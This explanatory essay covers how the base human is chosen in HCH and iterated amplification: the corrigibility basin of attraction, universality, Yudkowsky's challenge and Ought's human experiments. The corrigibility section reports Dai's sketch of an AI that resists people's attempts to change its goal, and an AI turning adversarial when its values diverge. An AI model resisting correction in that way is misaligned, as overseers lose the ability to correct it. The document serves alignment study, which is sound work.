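# Choosing the base human in HCH and iterated amplification

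## How HCH and iterated amplification work, and where the human enters

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised way of answering hard questions. A person receives a question and may hand parts of it to exact copies of themselves, who may hand parts of those to further copies, and so on. Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system to give roughly the answers that this tree of copies would give, without anyone having to run the tree. Both ideas belong to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, and both address the difficulty of supervising a system on questions that no person can judge.

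The behaviour of one person, called the base human or H, fills every position in the tree. When H trains the system, H is also its overseer, who need not be the user, the person the finished system should help. The usual argument for safety is that the whole system behaves well because each small piece does what a careful, well-meaning person would do. That argument depends heavily on whom the system's builders choose as H.

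### The ideal tree

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short post first published in January 2016, Paul Christiano (2018) asks the reader to imagine a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano offered this as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what someone would conclude if they could think about a question for far longer than they really can. In the Arbital version, *Humans consulting HCH*, he calls it "a pretty problematic model" with few rivals.

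*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on splitting up questions, uses the example "What is 351 × 5019?" Suppose that H can add and can multiply by a single digit, but cannot do long multiplication in the time allowed. The H at the top writes three subquestions, 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and sends each to a separate copy, who sees only that subquestion. The copy with 300 × 5019 asks a further copy for 3 × 5019, gets back 15,057, adds two zeros and returns 1,505,700. The other two return 250,950 and 5,019. The top H adds the three numbers and replies 1,761,669. Researchers call this whole process of splitting and reassembling "decomposition".

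Unlike arithmetic, most questions worth putting to HCH have no agreed procedure for answering them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transit system. The top H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness splits into which groups of riders each design serves badly, how many people it can carry, and how often it will break down. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and near the bottom of the tree a copy of H looks up what a comparable project cost. No formula determines how to weigh a shorter wait against a noisier street, or what level of risk is acceptable, so H has to make these judgments whenever H combines answers from lower in the tree.

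How H delegates also affects whether the tree produces an answer at all and whether HCH is well defined, because nothing in the definition forces the questions to get smaller. In the comments under Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ever ends, since if H responds by asking the machine, the simulated H will do the same. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that some strategies do fail. If H passes each question on unchanged, the delegation continues forever and no one does any work. H can make progress by answering what he can and splitting only what he can't. Christiano accepted a related worry in the same thread. If the questions never reach a point where H answers without delegating, then fixing H does not fix the answer, because many different sets of answers are consistent with the definition, and some could be bad. One commenter gave the example of an answer that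 brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano said that ruling out such cases takes work, and that he would not count on a method happening to find the good one.

The version described so far is called weak HCH, in which each copy answers one question and then ceases to exist. In strong HCH, a copy can also take follow-up questions, and messages can contain pointers to data or to other copies. The recipient can pass these pointers along without looking at what they refer to.

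How big is a tree of useful size? A commenter proposed ten levels, ten subquestions per person and one day of thinking each. The top level has 1 person, the next 10, the next 100, and the tenth has a billion:

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111 person-days

That is about 3 million person-years. Copies on the bottom row, who cannot delegate, do nine tenths of the labour, and the person at the top has a single day to read ten answers and write one. (The ideal stops each copy's clock while it waits for replies.) Asked what such a tree could do, Christiano first said "Depends on the human", then guessed that with pointers it might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. He added that most people are less optimistic. His questioner was too, and pointed out that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus, though neither of them had any evidence beyond intuition.

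### The training loop

Nobody can employ a billion copies of one person, so iterated amplification builds up to the tree in stages. It alternates two steps. In amplification, H answers a question with help from several copies of the current model. In distillation, a new model learns to produce the answers of that whole team directly, and faster. The new model then becomes the helper in the next round. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, puts the loop in a line of pseudocode, where A is the model:

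A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

H stays the same person throughout while the helper improves. The post's running example is a personal assistant. H, working for a client, assigns the client's meeting schedule to one copy of the model, the lunch order to another and the household budget to a third, then combines the results. The client is the user and H is the overseer, so the two roles can belong to different people with different interests.

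Christiano and colleagues describe the loop in more detail, calling the model X. Given a question, H writes a subquestion and X answers it, and this repeats a fixed number of times before H writes a final answer. The system records every decision H makes, and a second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would ask and how H would combine the replies. H′ then takes H's place and works with X to answer many more questions, and X trains on those questions and answers. All of these steps run in parallel, and H′ needs constant updating because the replies H has to deal with change as X changes.

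At the start X gives random answers, and H ignores them. H can answer some easy questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into easy ones that X handles, and X learns the answers to the harder questions too. At each stage H with several copies of X is a little better than X alone, and X learns to match that combination, which improves as X does.

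The link with the tree is easiest to see by counting humans. A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* imagined starting with a rock in place of a model and giving H two helpers per round. After n rounds, if every copy is faithful, the model imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1 humans. With ten helpers, each round multiplies the team by ten and adds one, so after ten rounds the team has 1,111,111,111 humans, the same as the example tree. The real H has worked for perhaps weeks or months by then.

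HCH assumes that every copy is perfectly faithful, but training does not produce perfect copies. In one task that Christiano and colleagues tried, X was always somewhat less accurate than the team it was learning from, and accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of depth. The guest post assumes that the first trained model is already close to human level. A reader objected that this is misleading, and Christiano and colleagues' training loop starts from an untrained model.

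Training also discards the tree of decomposed questions, so the finished model may reach its answers by a quite different route, including shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. The paper presents this as a strength, because solving the parts of a problem separately is often wasteful. Choosing a careful H therefore determines the source of the training data, but a builder cannot assume that the model reasons the way H does. *Epistemology of HCH*, an essay on the different meanings of the term, treats HCH mainly as an ideal for a question-answerer aligned with a given human, which methods such as iterated amplification try to approximate. A proposal needs separate arguments that the ideal is safe and that the approximation stays close to it.

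Even during training, the actual human H may take part only rarely. In the paper's version, H′ does most of the answering, and *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that the amplification step does not always need an actual human. (That survey covers the variant in which the model imitates the amplified human. In other variants, the model seeks the human's approval.) Because H makes few decisions, each one matters more. The method has no outside score to correct them, since the goal is defined only by how H splits questions and weighs the replies.

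According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, H must be able to break each piece of a task into clear smaller components and do the smallest ones alone. To defend a computer network, for instance, H would separate attacks on the servers from attacks on the routers, then ask how the two might interact. One of the smallest pieces would be judging whether a single line of a log file looks suspicious.

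In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a hard-coded program as H, so they did not test whether people can do this. The five tasks were small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, and it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 consultations of H per task, where ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. But the program never got tired, misread a subquestion or had opinions, so the results are evidence about the training loop and not about the choice of human, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

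No public work appears to have gone much further by October 2026. There is no sign of a capable system trained by this loop from one deliberately chosen person, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks decompose usefully as an open question. Deep Cogito, the company behind *Cogito v1 preview*, says it trains its models by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", but according to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, the models learn from their own reasoning instead of from an outside teacher.

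### "Suitably prudent and wise"

In his original post, Christiano hoped that the buildable versions of HCH might be as capable as the learning algorithm underneath them and might stay aligned with the human's enlightened judgement. He added in brackets, "At least when the human is suitably prudent and wise." The post does not define prudence or wisdom, or specify how much of either is suitable.

Later discussion has not filled the gap precisely. *Epistemology of HCH* observes that Christiano treats the human as a black box with certain guarantees, such as being "cooperative", "intelligent" and "reasonable", and that formalising those words is arguably as hard as formalising human values. If so, HCH has moved the difficulty into describing one person. That may still be progress, because people can often recognise a prudent colleague without being able to define prudence. But they form such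 impressions in ordinary situations, and a copy deep in the tree is in a strange one, with a day to answer a fragment of a question and no idea who is asking.

Better people may not make better base humans, either. The same essay discusses an argument by Joe Collman, originally about human judges of debates between AI systems. A judge who cares most about what is best for the world has a reason to reward a debater who offers a cure for a cancer instead of answering the dull question being debated. If the base human in HCH were that altruistic, the tree might answer more important questions than the one the user asked. Whether or not this would happen, the argument shows that a trait most people would call wise can work against getting the question answered.

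Christiano also pointed out that a more guarded human makes the system more likely to reflect that human's interests but less capable. He left open whether a prudent person could make the system both capable and likely to reflect their interests.

To illustrate how sharp the conflict can get with invented numbers, suppose the base human declines one question in twenty as too odd or too risky to answer, and any copy missing one of its ten replies gives up too. In the example tree, 95 per cent of questions on the bottom row get an answer, 57 per cent one row up (0.95 × 0.95¹⁰), and about a third of one per cent on the row above that, with seven more rows still to go. No sensible person would give up so easily, and a copy can always report that it made no progress and let its parent try another angle. Refusals are therefore tolerable only if the base human is good at working around gaps. Someone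 who never refuses avoids the problem, but will also act on whatever bad reply comes back.

Choosing a "prudent and wise" H therefore means answering several separate questions. How able must H be, and how much time does each copy need, before enough copies can work out anything that matters (the property called universality)? Does H have to share the user's values, or is it enough that H honestly tries to help? Which of H's mistakes will a billion copies all make, and can anyone find them beforehand? How much should the design leave to H's discretion, and how much of H remains after training? The protocol may also matter so much more than the person that any reasonable candidate would do.

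## Deciding whether the human supplies values or only a way of working

A builder may want H to supply values, so that the finished system gives the answers H would endorse after enough thought. Or the builder may want only a way of working, where H shows how to split up a question and help whoever asked it, and the values come from the user. Christiano has described the human's role in both ways at different times, and a person who suits one role may not suit the other.

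### H's values as the target

The idea of using one person's values as the target is older than HCH. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to write down a goal for a powerful AI without listing what people care about. In this approach, which Nick Bostrom named "indirect normativity", the designer specifies a procedure for finding the right values and tells the AI to follow whatever the procedure would produce. Christiano's procedure takes a model of a particular human, puts it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopts the values the model eventually settles on. The AI only has to reason about how this process would probably turn out, not run it.

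Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that did not obviously lead to something terrible. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI, and he said nobody would want to run an AI on these values.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts the same idea in a formula, where w is one way the world might turn out:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection

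The AI should then take the action with the highest expected U. U depends on who "I" is, so choosing a different person changes U and perhaps the action.

Christiano came closer to HCH in *Implementing our considered judgment*. There he imagines spending a few days on a question with a computer, friends to consult, and an oracle, J, that instantly answers any other question. He writes R[J] for the answers he would give with J's help. If R[J] = J, a few more days of thought would not change any of the oracle's answers, and J represents his considered judgment. A machine could query J with "What should the machine do?" and act on the answer.

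The definition uses the same person, in the same surroundings over the same few days, for every question. For some questions the choice of person hardly matters. Christiano's example is whether White can win a game of chess, which anyone careful enough can settle by asking about each possible move, then each reply, and so on to the end. The choice matters more for a question like "What should the machine do?", because two careful people could reach different answers that further thought would not change.

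If HCH is used to specify H's enlightened judgment, the correct answer is whatever H would conclude after reflection, including any prejudice of H's that survives it.

Critics doubted that a person's conclusions after idealised reflection deserve this authority. One argued that people in an ideal environment might become "very twisted" in ways nobody can predict, and that the procedure can't define human values because we can already describe how it might go wrong. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, suggested that an idealised human might look after their idealised self and neglect the real person outside. Vladimir Slepnev suggested that such a human might conclude that they were living in a simulation and change their behaviour. On this reading, both possibilities bear directly on whether H is suitable, although an employer would have little reason to consider them when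 hiring someone.

### Two jobs for humans

In December 2018, Dai argued that AI designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe, because people can also go wrong in unfamiliar situations. A commenter hoped to address this by training the people who supervise AI systems. Christiano replied that humans play two roles in iterated amplification, and that such training is relevant to only one.

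In the first role, humans show the system how to reason corrigibly, which means working out how to help someone while keeping that person informed and able to correct you. Builders need humans for this because nobody understands such reasoning well enough to write it down. Christiano said this role could disappear if theoretical work such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research on the foundations of agency succeeded. On this account, H substitutes for a missing theory, and H's opinions about how the world should go don't matter.

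The user fills the second role. The finished system tries to help users get what they "really" want, and the information about that lies in the users themselves, so highly trained supervisors can't stand in for them. For the first role, Christiano expected builders to train H and to use H in ways that tolerate its remaining flaws, since most of them will not go away.

He usually pictured the overseer as "something like a Google engineer" and the user as someone visiting google.com. He added that a system corrigible to the overseer is corrigible to the user only if the overseer has suitable motives. Because Google's engineers have imperfect motives, the resulting agent would probably be imperfectly corrigible to the user, much like other technologies. This matters for choosing H, because an engineer who wants visitors to buy the company's products could split "Which laptop suits me?" into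 questions about the laptops the company sells, and the system would learn to do the same.

The choice of role also affects whether the system should accept correction. In the same 2018 post, Dai sketched an AI whose final goal refers to what a group of idealised humans would conclude, and which learns from real humans only as a means to that goal. He said that such an AI should resist real people's attempts to change its final goal, because those people might have become corrupted. This makes sense if the purpose is to protect somebody's considered values, but not if the system is meant to help its user and stay open to correction. A builder who wants both to protect those values and to keep the system correctable has to specify which takes priority when the two aims conflict.

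### The basin of attraction

If H only has to demonstrate helpfulness, we still need to know how good the demonstration must be. Christiano's optimism rests on an argument from his June 2017 post *Corrigibility*. He uses "corrigible" broadly, to describe an AI that helps its overseer find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed and keep effective control of their resources.

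Suppose an AI designs its own successor. Most agents would prefer a successor that shares their goals, so if the first AI has a distorted version of the overseer's preferences, the successor will inherit the distortions, perhaps with new ones. A corrigible AI instead wants its successor to share the overseer's preferences. Its own idea of those preferences may be wrong, but it knows the overseer would want that idea to become more accurate, so it helps to repair its own defects. A neighbourhood of imperfect starting points therefore leads towards the same acceptable result. Christiano calls this neighbourhood a "basin of attraction" and compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, instead of along a balance beam.

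The argument requires the AI to start inside the basin, and Christiano thinks this is fairly easy. An AI does not need a detailed model of a person to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. He contrasts such an AI with one that accepts correction only because it sees correction as a way to promote long-term values it shares with the overseer. If its values differ even slightly from the overseer's, that AI becomes an adversary and stops cooperating. This is a strong reason to copy H's helpfulness rather than H's values, because small errors in copying values may never correct themselves.

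Christiano applied the same reasoning to amplification. As H and the helpers become a more capable team, the team's effective goals may drift. But the team will keep trying to notice and manage the drift unless it is large enough to destroy corrigibility. So the builder only has to check that the system stays corrigible from one round to the next, not measure how far its values have moved.

He warned at the start of the post that it was "rambling" and called the argument "not at all formal". He also granted that if an AI learns corrigible reasoning from examples, the learning can fail, and that learned corrigibility is not enough to protect against such failures.

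*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a later essay, argues that the process of repair stalls when developers can't yet observe the remaining defects. It compares AI developers to someone who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake. The builder soon finds the leaks and the drag, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and for that the builder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Developers likewise test an AI while it has little control and has thought little about its own aims, so they can't find and repair defects that appear only later. The AI can't simply report these defects either, because it is also guessing about how it will change.

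Suppose, for illustration, that a system has 100 defects, that its overseers can recognise 64 of them, and that each round of repair removes half of the recognisable defects that remain. The total falls to 68 after one round, 52 after two and 37 after six. Further rounds achieve almost nothing, because the overseers can't recognise 36 of the remaining 37. More perceptive overseers would leave fewer defects, so the quality of the person still matters even if the basin exists.

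The essay concludes that this route is nearly certain to fail. Its author reached that estimate by trying to imagine hidden flaws, and concedes that this is hard to do without bias. The claim that flaws nobody can detect will go unrepaired is more persuasive than the estimate.

There is little evidence to settle the matter. Like Christiano, Max Harms expects an attractor basin for corrigibility, but he disputes Christiano's view that corrigibility will emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's short-term preferences. Harms wants to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. According to Wilbin's account of an interview with him, there has been essentially no empirical work (benchmarks, training runs or papers) on this proposal.

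### When the trainer and the user are different people

Dai noticed that in *Corrigibility* a single person trains the system, receives its help and supplies the preferences it learns. When an engineer trains the system and a website visitor uses it, one person no longer fills all these roles. Dai asked which of two schemes Christiano had in mind. In one, the overseer trains the system to be corrigible to herself, and it helps the user because she wants it to. In the other, she trains it to be corrigible to a generic user, and someone "plugs in" a real user later. Dai also asked whether, if Christiano meant the second scheme, he had checked that the basin argument still applied.

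This worry is serious. When the overseer is also the user, the person who suffers from a mistake can correct it. When they are different people, a system that is corrigible to the overseer corrects its departures from what the overseer wants. If she is content with a result that the user dislikes, the system has nothing to correct by that standard. It has reached the bottom of the basin, even though the user wants a different result.

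Christiano replied that the first description was "basically right", though his explanation had parts of both. The overseer trains a general question-answerer to be corrigible to whoever asks it a question. The builders then turn it into an agent by having it answer questions about what the agent should do. When a customer, Alice, asks something, the question-answerer receives a question about her: what should the agent do to be corrigible to Alice, given what she asked? The overseer works on this kind of question during training, so nobody swaps in a new person at the end.

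This addresses Dai's narrower concern, that the system might learn to serve one person and then have to serve another. It helps Alice less, because H still decides what being corrigible to Alice involves. If H has a biased idea of that, the system may get steadily better at following it. Alice can object, but her objection affects the system only if H's way of working takes it into account.

Dai then pointed out that a company's AI would not do everything Alice asked. It would presumably refuse to reveal its own source code or explain how to hack into a bank, and Google would not let her modify it or shut it down. He asked why Christiano called this corrigibility, and proposed "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" instead. The distinction matters because, if the company limits what users can correct, users can rely on the basin argument only within those limits.

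During the same exchange Christiano said that he was "no longer as convinced" that corrigibility was the right concept for behaviour inside amplification, though he still thought it described the finished agent's outward behaviour well. He left his reasons for a later post. One difficulty, which he may or may not have had in mind, is that copies with good intentions can still decompose a question badly. A copy deep in the tree that doesn't know who is asking can be perfectly helpful to the copy above and still do nothing for Alice if the question it received was a poor one.

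### An overseer who dislikes debt

Suppose Alice wants to open a bakery that costs £60,000 to set up, and she has £20,000. She asks the system how to finance the rest. H dislikes debt, having watched a parent lose a business to creditors. Alice can borrow £40,000 over five years at 8 per cent, which costs about £811 a month or £9,730 a year. Or a partner will put in £40,000 in return for 40 per cent of the profits for as long as the bakery runs. (The figures are invented, and they assume that a failed bakery has nothing left to sell.)

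| How the bakery does | With the loan | With the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Makes £30,000 a year | Alice pays £9,730 a year for five years | Alice pays £12,000 a year indefinitely |
| Makes £10,000 a year | Alice pays £9,730 and keeps £270 | Alice pays £4,000 and keeps £6,000 |
| Closes after one year | Alice still owes about £33,200 | Alice owes nothing |

The better choice depends on the bakery's prospects and on how Alice feels about risk and sharing control.

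On the first reading, H supplies the values. The system answers "What should Alice do?" as H would after long reflection, and some of the copies will probably examine H's dislike of debt. If the dislike rests on a mistaken belief, perhaps that most small firms default on their loans, a copy who looks up the figures can remove it. But H may hold as a matter of principle that nobody should promise money they might be unable to repay, and reflection may only strengthen that view. The tree's answer is then that Alice should find a partner, and on this reading that advice is correct even if Alice would happily borrow. Her own attitude to debt counts for as much as H thinks it should. A tolerant H might think it should count for nearly everything. Alice would then get the same advice as from a system built to serve her, but only because H happens to be tolerant.

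On the other reading, the question becomes "What would help Alice finance the bakery, given what Alice wants?" A conscientious H tries to set the dislike aside when weighing the answers. By then it may already have done its work, because H has chosen the subquestions. H might ask:

- What happens to Alice if she can't make the repayments?
- Why do new bakeries usually fail?
- What could a partner contribute besides money?

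Each copy replies accurately and expresses no opinion about debt. The top H reads the replies and reasonably concludes from them that a partner is safer. But H never asked whether Alice would mind sharing decisions, or what a 40 per cent share would cost if the bakery did well, so the £12,000 a year never comes up.

The dislike can also enter through small acts of caution lower down. Say the bakery will take £75,000 a year and cost £45,000 to run, which leaves the £30,000 in the first row of the table. A copy estimates the running costs and adds 10 per cent to be safe, because someone may borrow on the strength of the figure. The two copies above it each add another 10 per cent for the same reason. Each margin looks reasonable, but together they raise the estimate by about a third (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331) to about £59,900, and the forecast profit falls to about £15,100. On the original forecast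 the partner takes more than the loan repayments, but on the new one the partner takes about £6,000 a year, which is less.

Alice can correct some of this. If the system tells her that it favoured a partner because debt is stressful, she can reply that she doesn't find it stressful, and a corrigible system will reconsider. Christiano's basin argument works as intended here, but it works much less well for the question that H left out, because Alice has no reason to notice that a comparison is missing. The simplest remedy is for H to add a subquestion: "What would an adviser who is comfortable with debt want to know?" The copy of H who answers it also dislikes debt, but even a reluctant answer is likely to mention what the partner's share would cost in a good year.

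### What each reading demands of H's character

If H supplies the values, H needs more than sound opinions today, because the system reports the opinions H would reach after far more reflection than any real person has done. H's values have to improve with reflection without turning into a grand theory. H also has to care about people whose lives are quite different from H's own, and keep caring in circumstances as strange as those Dai and Slepnev described. A builder can't observe any of this directly and has to infer it from how H behaves in ordinary life. Even if H is admirable, Alice can still ask why this person's view of debt should govern her bakery.

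If H only demonstrates a way of working, H can be wrong about debt and still do the job. H has to want Alice to get what she wants, and be curious enough to find out what that is. H also has to know their own leanings well enough to ask questions that go against them, and to put Alice's interests ahead of their own or an employer's. Good accountants and solicitors do much of this for clients whose choices they wouldn't make themselves. Their clients can say afterwards whether they felt understood, so a builder choosing H has some evidence, although clients too may not notice that a question went unasked.

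This second standard is easier to meet and to check, which makes it the better choice for a system with many users. H still has to make moral decisions, including when to refuse, as with the bank, and how to distinguish what Alice "really" wants from what she says in a panic the night before the lease expires.

The question at the top of the tree often shows which reading a proposal relies on. H has to use H's own values to answer "What should be done?", but only has to help Alice when the question is "What would help Alice, by her own lights?" In practice, the question will most likely be something like "What is the best way to finance this bakery?", which doesn't specify whose idea of "best" to use. H will then have to choose, probably without noticing.

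## Setting the ability and time the human needs

A base human, H, who sincerely wants to help Alice finance her bakery also needs the ability to do so. Each copy of H has limited time, starts with only what H already knows, and may see only part of the problem. HCH is appealing because a copy who gets stuck can delegate, which should largely make up for these limits. If it does, a builder can choose H mainly for character and accept fairly ordinary ability. But below some level of ability, extra copies may add labour without adding understanding. A kind but limited H would then produce a system that either fails at hard questions or answers them by methods that no copy can follow.

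### Universality

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but humans can't understand it. He calls a system universal if it has no such limit. He thinks the safety of iterated amplification depends largely on whether HCH is universal, because overseers who can't follow a model's reasoning can't tell what the model is doing.

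HCH easily achieves a weaker kind of universality. As Ought points out, copies who can delegate and pass pointers can run any computer program, since each copy only has to perform one step of it. Ought (2018) showed how little a person has to do for this to work. Using a prototype that records and reuses a human's actions, Derek Elkins worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The prototype could then evaluate every other expression automatically, including ones that never finish. A patient child could therefore be the human at every node of a tree that runs any program, but someone else would have to supply the program, and the child would learn nothing about what it does.

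Christiano wants more than this. He calls the stronger property "ascription universality", an awkward name that he chose partly to mark it as provisional. It compares a question-answering system, A, with some other computation, C. We find out what A believes by asking it. We may work out what C "believes" in any reasonable way, for instance by assuming that a chess program is trying to win and inferring from its moves which positions it rates highly. A dominates C if an onlooker who learned about both sets of beliefs would always side with A. Writing E for the onlooker's expectations and E_A for A's, the condition is

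E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about what A and C believe.

Suppose a neural network trained on the accounts of thousands of small firms gives Alice's bakery an 80 per cent chance of closing within two years, and HCH gives it 30 per cent. The copies may have examined the network, found that its estimate was high because of her short lease, and discovered that she has an option to renew. An onlooker told both figures would then believe 30. But if the copies never found out why the network gave 80, its estimate may reflect something they missed, so the onlooker should move some way towards 80, and HCH does not dominate the network.

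No fixed team can dominate every program, because more sophisticated programs always exist. Christiano therefore lets the team grow with the complexity of C, and hopes that it needs to be larger only by a constant factor. HCH should cope well with a program that makes a series of logical deductions, since the copies can follow them and check whether the starting assumptions fit the data. Christiano worries much more about programs that work without any argument people can understand for why they do. To learn from such a program, the copies would have to infer from its track record what its internal quantities mean and when to trust them. This is difficult statistical work, and an H who has never studied statistics would have to reinvent the subject first.

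The definition also depends on who the onlooker is. If Christiano is the onlooker, a system built from somebody else can't be universal unless it knows everything he knows. Taken literally, the definition rules out an H who knows no chemistry if the onlooker is a chemist. Christiano regards this as a flaw in the definition. When a commenter objected that people shouldn't by default trust a viewpoint poorer than their own, he replied that someone should still be fairly happy to learn that a version of themselves who knew little chemistry would expect good results from an AI. He allowed that such an AI might cause a disaster that any chemist would have foreseen. A builder can reduce that risk by choosing an H who knows something about the fields in which the system could do damage.

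### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2018 that short-lived people could not be combined, in a way they would understand, into something much more capable. Christiano had invited him to name a task that such a system couldn't do. Yudkowsky imagined copies of a bright person who has learned only arithmetic and can get as far as algebra in a day. Each copy lives for at most one day, and he asked how they would invent Hessian-free optimisation.

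Hessian-free optimisation is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training uses the rates at which the network's error changes as each of its internal numbers changes. Hessian-free optimisation also uses how those rates themselves change (the second derivatives), without writing out the full table of them. That table, the "Hessian", would have a trillion entries for a network with a million such numbers. Yudkowsky picked this method because he knew of no everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus use it in a design. Acceleration gives people a feel for a second derivative, but not for Hessian-free optimisation. He also ruled out letting the copies blindly carry out the steps of some cleverer program, since their good intentions would then not affect what the program did.

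His second version was blunter. He had understood Christiano to say that the first agents might be less intelligent than an average human, and he doubted that people with an IQ of 90, living a day each, would ever invent fire or the wheel. He was far more optimistic about a civilisation of long-lived Christianos. But the training method needs many examples of H at work, and H can't produce enough if each takes a month.

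Adding copies of H increases the total labour but gives no single copy more time to learn. Suppose H would need 60 days of study to get from algebra to the mathematics of neural networks. The ten-level tree described earlier contains more than a billion person-days, yet no copy in it ever has more than one day of experience. Copies can write notes for each other, and after many attempts they might produce a textbook clear enough to cut the 60 days to 20, but every reader would still run out of time on the first day.

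Yudkowsky also argued that amplification can only work if whatever it amplifies is capable of becoming very smart in the limit. Christiano commented that he thought humans, even ones with little time, would eventually converge on good enough answers. This is close to the point in dispute. In a more useful comment, he proposed running the experiment on something simpler than inventing new algorithms, which was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He agreed that well-meaning copies could end up carrying out a harmful search for solutions, which would put everyone "back to square one". He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can break thinking into parts, and he hoped to find small concrete tasks on which their predictions differed.

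Christiano had already posed a similar problem in *Capability amplification* (2019), a post first published in 2016. He imagines copies of a person who has never encountered calculus, who must write a very good textbook on general relativity with each copy working for one day. The natural approach is for at least one copy to understand the theory, but a day may not be enough for that. The understanding then has to be spread across many copies, none of whom understands the theory alone, and they must still write individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem." A copy could probably learn in a day why a falling person feels weightless, but explaining why Mercury's orbit drifts by 43 arcseconds a century requires the equations.

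His later guess that the ten-level tree might get from no calculus to general relativity seems surprisingly optimistic by comparison. When his questioner asked what people at each level would spend their days doing, nobody in the thread answered in detail. It's best to treat the estimate as an intuition about talented people.

*Capability amplification* uses "obstruction" to mean a barrier that a method of combining agents can't get past if the agents start below it. In its simplest example, a person's brain contains a secret rule that answers yes or no to a series of signals arriving one per second. If each copy of the person lives for N seconds, no arrangement of copies can find out how the rule responds to N + 1 signals. Nothing is lost if the rule is arbitrary, but it might encode something valuable, such as how to make accurate predictions. Some real expertise seems to be like this.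 A doctor may recognise an illness only after watching a patient for a week, and copies of that doctor who each see the patient for an hour may never recognise it.

### Four kinds of ability

These arguments often treat ability as a single thing. In Yudkowsky's first example, H is bright but lacks knowledge and has limited time. In his second, H also lacks intelligence. A builder has to decide what H already knows, how long each copy gets, how good H is at splitting up questions, and how intelligent H is in general.

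Missing facts are the easiest gap to fill. In *Capability amplification*, someone who doesn't know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water asks how to measure solubility, then asks for the figures. About 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar dissolve in a litre, and the person can compare the two by division. Copies of H know only what H knows, so they need a reference library or a way to run experiments to find facts H doesn't know.

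Missing concepts are different, because each copy must learn them from the beginning. One clear remedy is to choose an H who already knows calculus, statistics and whatever else the system is likely to need. Both thought experiments exclude such an H by design. Choosing one may also only postpone the problem, because a powerful system could need ideas as far beyond a well-educated H as calculus is beyond the algebra student. Christiano thought the most interesting barrier was a concept slightly too complicated for any one copy.

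Adding copies to the tree can provide any total number of hours, but not one long stretch of attention. Each copy has to read the question, decide what to do, and make sense of the replies. Suppose that takes eight minutes. A ten-minute limit then leaves two minutes for useful work and a fifteen-minute limit leaves seven, so raising the limit by half more than triples the time for useful work. If the limit is below eight minutes, there is no progress, however many copies there are. This is the clearest sense in which a threshold must exist, although where it falls depends on the question and on how well the previous copy explained it.

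Longer turns make H's answers slower to collect. The easiest of Christiano and colleagues' toy tasks needed about 6,000 consultations of H. At fifteen minutes each, a real person could supply those in 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. At a full day each, they would take about 24 years. Real tasks would presumably need more examples than toy ones, so builders will feel constant pressure to shorten the turns, possibly until H no longer has enough time to think properly.

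Copies can also help with decomposition. H can ask another copy, "How should I split this up?", and Ought expected that a mature system would decide for itself where to direct its effort. But the copy who replies has the same skill as the one who asked. Ought notes that a copy can spoil the overall result by choosing a bad decomposition or by failing to say how far others can rely on an answer. Decomposition is a skill people can practise, so it makes sense to train H in it.

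General intelligence is the hardest to assess. It might mean how complicated an idea a person can keep in mind and how quickly they grasp a new one. Writing things down and delegating make up for some of it, but nobody has measured how much. Yudkowsky's figure of IQ 90, which about a quarter of people fall below, was an illustration rather than a result. The cleverest candidate isn't necessarily the best choice either. Chris Leong pointed out in the comments on *Capability amplification* that a worse agent may improve more under amplification than a better one. For example, someone slower who writes clear subquestions could make a better base human than a brilliant person who does everything in their head and leaves cryptic notes.

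### Tests with people

The toy experiments of 2018 don't help determine how much ability or time H needs, because they used a program in place of H. OpenAI said at the time that using an actual human "introduces complications".

Ought used people to study "factored cognition", its name for the underlying idea that people might solve hard intellectual problems through many small, self-contained pieces of work. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of them, participants split reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, into trees of subquestions. In all but the last session they worked under time limits, usually 90 seconds per piece.

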